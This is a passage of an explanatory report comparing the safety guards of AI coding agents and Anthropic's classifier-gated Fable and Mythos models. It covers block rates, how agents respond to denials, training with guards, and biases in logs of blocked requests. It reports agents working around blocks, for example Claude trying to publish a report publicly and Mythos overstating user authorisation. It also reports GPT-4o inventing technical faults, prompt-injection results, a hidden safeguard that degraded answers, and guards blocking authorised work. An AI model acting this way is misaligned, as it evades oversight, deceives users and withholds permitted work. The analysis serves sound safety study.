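A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse.

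### Claude Code and Cursor

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar guard called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its original version. Cursor, a company whose coding software includes AI agents, also has a similar guard, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
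| What the guard can read | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results | User messages and tool calls | The proposed action in context, and files in the workspace |
| What it blocks | Leaking private data, searching for credentials, weakening security, serious irreversible damage | More than twenty kinds of action, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security and skipping review | Actions too risky for what the user asked |
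| What the agent receives | Reasons, and an instruction to find a safer path or ask | Reasons, and an instruction to find a safer path without getting round the block | An explanation it can use to choose a safer path |

Claude Code's guard isn't shown what the agent writes, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It isn't shown tool results either, which protects it from instructions planted in them. Anthropic found that including both made the guard worse at catching overeager actions. When the user's messages were left out too, the guard caught the most dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

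The disadvantage is that the guard lacks some facts. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the guard can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Cursor chose to give its guard more information. Whether a command to run a script is safe depends on the script, so the guard can open the file and check.

On 10,000 real tool calls, Claude Code's guard blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

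Claude Code escalates to a person after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 harmless calls, so a very long session could stop even if the agent did nothing wrong. Codex avoids this by counting only recent reviews toward its limit.

Cursor's guard blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Block rates don't show which product is stricter, because each product's guard reviews a different selection of actions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a small outside test, found that Codex's guard approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. Each review used about 6,000 input tokens in Codex and between 30,000 and 180,000 in Claude Code.

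False alarms are worse when the user can't correct them. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes three episodes in which a guard blocked a clearly authorised action and left no way to proceed. In a related case, a guard rejected a review that the user had explicitly agreed to, because the consent came through another task's output rather than directly from the user.

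Without these guards, a person often has to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

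How much a guard adds also depends on the agent it protects. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks. Without a guard, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, and none succeeded with auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without a guard and 5.83% with Auto-review. The attacks were new to all these models, but Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

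### Three responses to a denial

After a denial, an agent can look for a safer alternative, stop, or pursue the same end another way. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude did the last of these after an ordinary error. An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which would have leaked it. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

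A blocked agent is sometimes right to find another route. If a company blocks one download site but allows another that has the same software, using the second site respects the rule, unless the company has forbidden the software itself. An agent that gets only an error message may be unable to tell whether the site or the software is forbidden. This is a good reason to explain denials, including whether the method or the outcome is being refused.

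The wording of a denial can also do harm. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that what a denial message suggests affects whether agents stop or keep pursuing the refused outcome. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

OpenAI says that when the reviewer denies a request, Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution more than half the time. However, the reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could make requests that look harmless or act inside the sandbox. The reported share of acceptable solutions therefore depends on how reliable the reviewer and the sandbox are.

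Developers can also tell an agent in advance how to respond when it lacks a permission. In one setting of *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, the agent asks for the missing permission. In another, it suggests a way to avoid the restricted resource or asks how to proceed. In a third, it retries until the system grants the permission automatically. *AC4A* describes the first two as the most secure, provided that a person sets the permissions.

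Developers can also avoid having to block calls to unsafe tools by removing those tools from the agent's list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends this so that the agent can't try the tools or argue for an exception. If developers also do this in training, the agent gets no practice responding to blocked calls, as with a shield that offers only safe actions.

An agent can stop honestly only if it is free to say why it stopped. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee who had to help customers but couldn't carry out their main request. As long as the model could break character or refer the customer elsewhere, it did so and made nothing up in 360 turns. The researchers then removed the honest options one by one. In 6 of 8 long sessions, the model invented technical faults to explain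 why it couldn't help.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers designed the instructions to leave it no honest option, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. It still suggests checking that an agent's other instructions don't forbid it from telling the user about a denial.

### What is known about the products' training

OpenAI has published little about whether Codex trained with its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model is "trained to obey policy", which could mean training with the reviewer, with simpler rules or with written instructions alone. Anthropic and Cursor explain how they built and tuned their guards, but not whether the agents trained with them.

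OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained some of their models with these guards. Anthropic penalised Mythos Preview in training for giving itself too much access, so at least one of its models has practised respecting limits. Both companies have also released new models since introducing the guards, and could have included the guards in training. A model's good recovery from denials doesn't show that it trained with a guard, since the Qwen models sometimes recovered from denials by a guard they had never trained with.

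Even an agent trained with the original auto mode would now work with a different guard. Outside testers attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded by giving the guard more information about the code repository it was protecting. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Claude Code's guard can now also check whether code is going to a public or private destination.

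Even if a developer did leave the reviewer on during training, the agent might learn little from it. At 7 denials per 10,000 actions, a million actions would produce only about 700. To give the agent more practice, the developer would need tasks that lead to the sandbox boundary more often. In the terms of closed-loop identification, the ordinary tasks provide too little excitation. (This is an inference from the deployment figures, and denials may be more common in training.)

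### An agent trained on its guard's signals

Mou et al. and Sun et al. trained their guards and left the agents unchanged. Zhou, Jiang et al. (*SiLR*, 2026) also trained the agent, using signals from the guard, and then switched the guard off.

The agent had to repair a simulated power network with some overloaded lines, which usually took several actions. The guard tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and allowed it only if no new line became overloaded and no existing overload got more than slightly worse. After a refusal, the agent could make another proposal, up to three per step.

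The guard helped even without any training. In one set of tests with Qwen3-14B, the agent repaired the network in 1 of 21 attempts without the guard and in all 21 with it. A stricter guard, which allowed only actions that removed every overload at once, led to no repairs, because no single action could do that. So a guard added after training can make an agent more successful if the guard allows partial progress and lets the agent try again.

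For the training experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and nine of the hardest scenarios. The guard stayed on throughout training. They compared three ways of rewarding an action that made progress without finishing the repair:

- **Detailed progress:** the reward depended on how much each overload shrank, with a deduction if any got worse.
- **Verdict only:** every such action that the guard allowed earned the same reward.
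- **Number of overloads:** the reward depended on how many lines were no longer overloaded.

The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent repaired the network.

| Training reward | Guard on | Guard off |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Detailed progress | 95.6% | 84.4% |
| Verdict only | 88.9% | 73.3% |
| Number of overloads | 88.9% | 66.7% |

All three trained agents did better than the untrained one when the guard was on, but two of them did worse than it when the guard was off. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to dependence on the guard. As with the Crazyflie drone, a developer who tested only with the guard on would have missed the problem.

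The detailed reward seems to have avoided it, but the evidence is limited. Each trained agent's percentage comes from 45 attempts, so 84.4% is only three more successes than the untrained agent's rate would give. On 15 scenarios that weren't used in training, the difference was larger, with 14 repairs compared with 9.

This resembles the difference between denials with and without an explanation, except that here the extra information went into the reward instead of a message. A reward based only on the verdict treats every permitted step as equally good, so the agent can rely on the guard to reject bad steps without learning which permitted steps are best.

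All three agents trained with the guard on, so the experiment can't show how much of the dependence came from the guard's presence and how much from the reward. Separating the two would require training another agent on the same scenarios and rewards with the guard off, then testing it with the guard on and off.

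## One Claude model released with two sets of classifiers

Testing the same weights with and without a safeguard shows how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Anthropic sells one model in roughly those two conditions. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and runs behind strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser classifiers, and organisations that work in those fields can apply to use it.

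The two versions share their weights, and so their training, but they are deployed with different classifiers. At least one of them therefore runs under different oversight from what it was trained under, whichever classifiers, if any, Anthropic used then.

### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits or testing a system's defences by attacking it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, two other Claude models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This fallback resembles a robot's safety filter, which substitutes another action for the one it blocks.

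Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that, without notifying the user, made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible. Users would now see each switch to Opus 4.8, and programs that call the model would receive a reason.

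It is less clear whether Fable itself receives any sign of a block, because another model writes the reply. If the conversation later returns to Fable, the transcript may simply contain an answer that Fable didn't write.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, reports that the underlying model, Mythos, occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

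### How the classifiers work

An input classifier reads a request before the model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used both. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to write many examples of both harmful and harmless requests and answers, and the classifiers are trained on them. At each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.

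On real traffic, this system refused an additional 0.38% of requests and increased the compute used for inference by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both figures. Its classifier reads the answer together with the conversation, because a list of temperatures and times could belong to a bread recipe or to something dangerous. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the compute needed to apply the full classifier to everything.

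The saving comes from working in two stages, and Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards use the same design. A probe reads the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway, and escalates traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated traffic, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block it. In an invented example, if 4% of traffic reaches a classifier that uses a quarter as much compute as the main model, the classifier adds only 1% to the total compute.

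Fable probably blocks far more than 0.05% of requests. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that under 5% of sessions triggered the fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But Fable's classifiers also cover work that could serve either attack or defence, and with version 5.1 Anthropic accepted blocking some harmless requests in return for a wider safety margin.

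Anthropic has been narrowing the blocks since. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the previous ones.

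Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, describes the 55% as a fall in mistaken blocks only, while Pogorelec describes it as a fall in all blocks. If Pogorelec is right, and if the traffic was similar and the new classifiers still block every harmful request that the old ones blocked, then at least 55% of Fable 5.1's blocks were of harmless requests.

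### Tests with and without the classifiers

In July 2026, many users decided that Fable 5 had become less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmark soon showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users had observed the model and its classifiers together, and they blamed the model for an effect of the classifier. The safeguard that Anthropic originally kept invisible would have made this mistake harder to detect.

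In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. paddo points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Because the two models have identical weights, the gap measures how much the score falls when false alarms cause a weaker model to take over, apart from some chance variation between runs.

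Most other results come from only one version. Anthropic ran the 5.1 cybersecurity tests on Mythos with all safeguards off, to measure what the model itself could do. In one test, Mythos wrote working exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gave no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1, reasoning that the classifiers fired throughout these tests, which would make Fable's results nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8.

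The launch results for 5.2 are similar. Deutscher reports Fable's scores in science and coding, and Pogorelec reports that Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes biology exercises that also used Mythos. None of these results compares the two versions on the same task or measures how the model's behaviour changes when a classifier intervenes.

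For version 5, Anthropic tested Mythos for misaligned behaviour and expected Fable to behave similarly because it has the same underlying model. That is reasonable when no classifier intervenes, but when one does, an Opus model answers instead. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the 5.1 safeguards ran on the fallback model. A safety assessment of Fable therefore has to cover its fallback models too.

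Comparing the two versions' usage logs wouldn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because Mythos's users work for organisations that Anthropic has vetted and make different requests than the general public does. An experimenter would have to give both versions the same requests.

### A log without the blocked requests

Classifiers can also affect future models by changing what data the developer logs. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and no harmless ones. If the developer doesn't log blocked requests, the log contains 9,910 requests, of which 10 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

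Removing the classifier would let through ten times as many harmful requests, but a developer who relied on the log alone might conclude that such requests are too rare to justify a classifier.

The ten that remain are also a poor sample of the original hundred, because they are the ones the classifier missed. The log doesn't mark them as harmful, so if the developer trains a new classifier on the log and treats every answered request as harmless, the new classifier will learn to miss the same kinds of requests.

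It could learn something worse. Suppose the 90 blocked requests all named a certain pathogen, and so did 60 harmless requests, perhaps from students.

| Requests | Received | Harmful | Logged | Harmful in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the pathogen | 150 | 90 (60%) | 60 | 0 (0%) |
| Don't name it | 9,850 | 10 (0.1%) | 9,850 | 10 (0.1%) |

Even if reviewers find and label all ten harmful requests in the log, a classifier trained on it will treat the pathogen's name as a sign that a request is safe. In reality, most requests that name the pathogen are harmful.

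### Asthma and pneumonia

Medicine has a well-known precedent. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

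Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was effective. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

A neural network had predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but the project decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same asthma rule, or similar rules that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that showed doctors how much each factor contributed to the prediction. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time a doctor could see and correct it.

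The hospital records included the asthmatic patients, unlike a log that omits blocked requests. Fable's fallback could produce records more like the hospital's. If a developer logged all 10,000 requests in the example with their replies, the log would include the 90 harmful requests, each followed by a safe answer from another model. Someone who judged requests by how the conversations ended would conclude that naming the pathogen never leads to harm. The log therefore needs to include the classifier's verdict and the name of the model that replied.

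Recording who replied also matters if the developer trains a new model on the conversations. Otherwise, the new model could learn to answer biology questions from an older and weaker one. (These are inferences about what could happen to any developer, not reports of how Anthropic uses its logs.)

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to log the blocked requests. Storage is cheap, but the developer would be storing the most dangerous requests it receives, along with private data from people whose requests were harmless. According to Forrester, Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic mandatory when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rule like that gives reviewers a month to examine a request before it is deleted.

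Someone needs to review the blocks, because a real classifier has false alarms. If it wrongly blocked 0.38% of the 9,900 harmless requests, about 38 of its 128 blocks would be mistakes. At 0.05%, about 5 of its 95 blocks would be mistakes. A new classifier trained on the unreviewed verdicts would learn those mistakes.

A log of blocked requests doesn't include the harmful requests that the classifier missed. Reviewers can find those only by reading a random sample of the requests it allowed. The table below uses the original example with no false alarms, and assumes that reviewers always recognise a harmful request.

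| Requests reviewed | Number of reviews | Harmful requests found, on average | Of these, missed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocked requests | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Random sample of everything | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| All blocked requests and 1,000 allowed ones | 1,090 | 91 | 1 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

Reviewing every block and sampling the rest makes the best use of reviewers' time, but even reviewing 1,000 allowed requests would find none of the ten about a third of the time. With a two-stage classifier, the developer could check more traffic in the same reviewing time by running the second stage, which takes more compute, on a random sample of requests that the probe hadn't escalated. People would then read only the requests it flagged. This would still miss anything that both stages miss.

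Reweighting takes far fewer resources because it needs no extra records. It gives a logged request more weight if similar requests were unlikely to get through. In the example, a harmful request had a 10% chance of getting through, so each of the ten logged harmful requests counts as ten. Together they count as 100, which restores harmful requests to their correct share of 1%.

However, the developer has to identify the ten and know the 10% figure, which is hard to estimate without data on the blocks. The estimate of 100 is also imprecise. If each harmful request independently had a 10% chance of getting through, the number that did would typically vary by about 3, and the estimate by about 30.

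Reweighting also can't recover any kind of request that never gets through. In the pathogen example, it gives the right total but attributes all 100 harmful requests to people who didn't name the pathogen. No weight can fix this, because the log contains no harmful requests from people who did name the pathogen.

Letting a few blocked requests through at random would supply the missing cases, as deliberately varying the inputs does in a factory, but the developer would be knowingly answering dangerous requests. More safely, the developer could run the model on blocked requests offline, in a sandbox, and never send the answers to anyone. This would show what the model would have written, but not what the person would have done with it. It would also create dangerous text that the developer would have to protect or delete.

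Reweighting is much more reliable when the developer chooses the probability that each request is reviewed. If reviewers read all the blocked requests and a random tenth of the allowed ones, each harmful request they find counts once if it was blocked and ten times if it was allowed. These weights are exact, so the only uncertainty comes from the small number of harmful allowed requests in the sample and from reviewers' errors.

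A developer can also train a classifier on examples that don't come from logs. The constitutional method generates examples from written rules, so an earlier classifier can't remove a whole category of harmful requests from them. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected a set of harmful exchanges and repeatedly added new ones from automated testing. A developer can use such examples to train a classifier what to block, but not to measure how common each kind of request is among real users.

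None of these methods recovers requests that people have stopped making. A biologist whose work Fable keeps blocking may switch to another company's model, and so may someone planning an attack. Anthropic could see some of the missing legitimate work in Mythos's traffic, but only from organisations it has approved.
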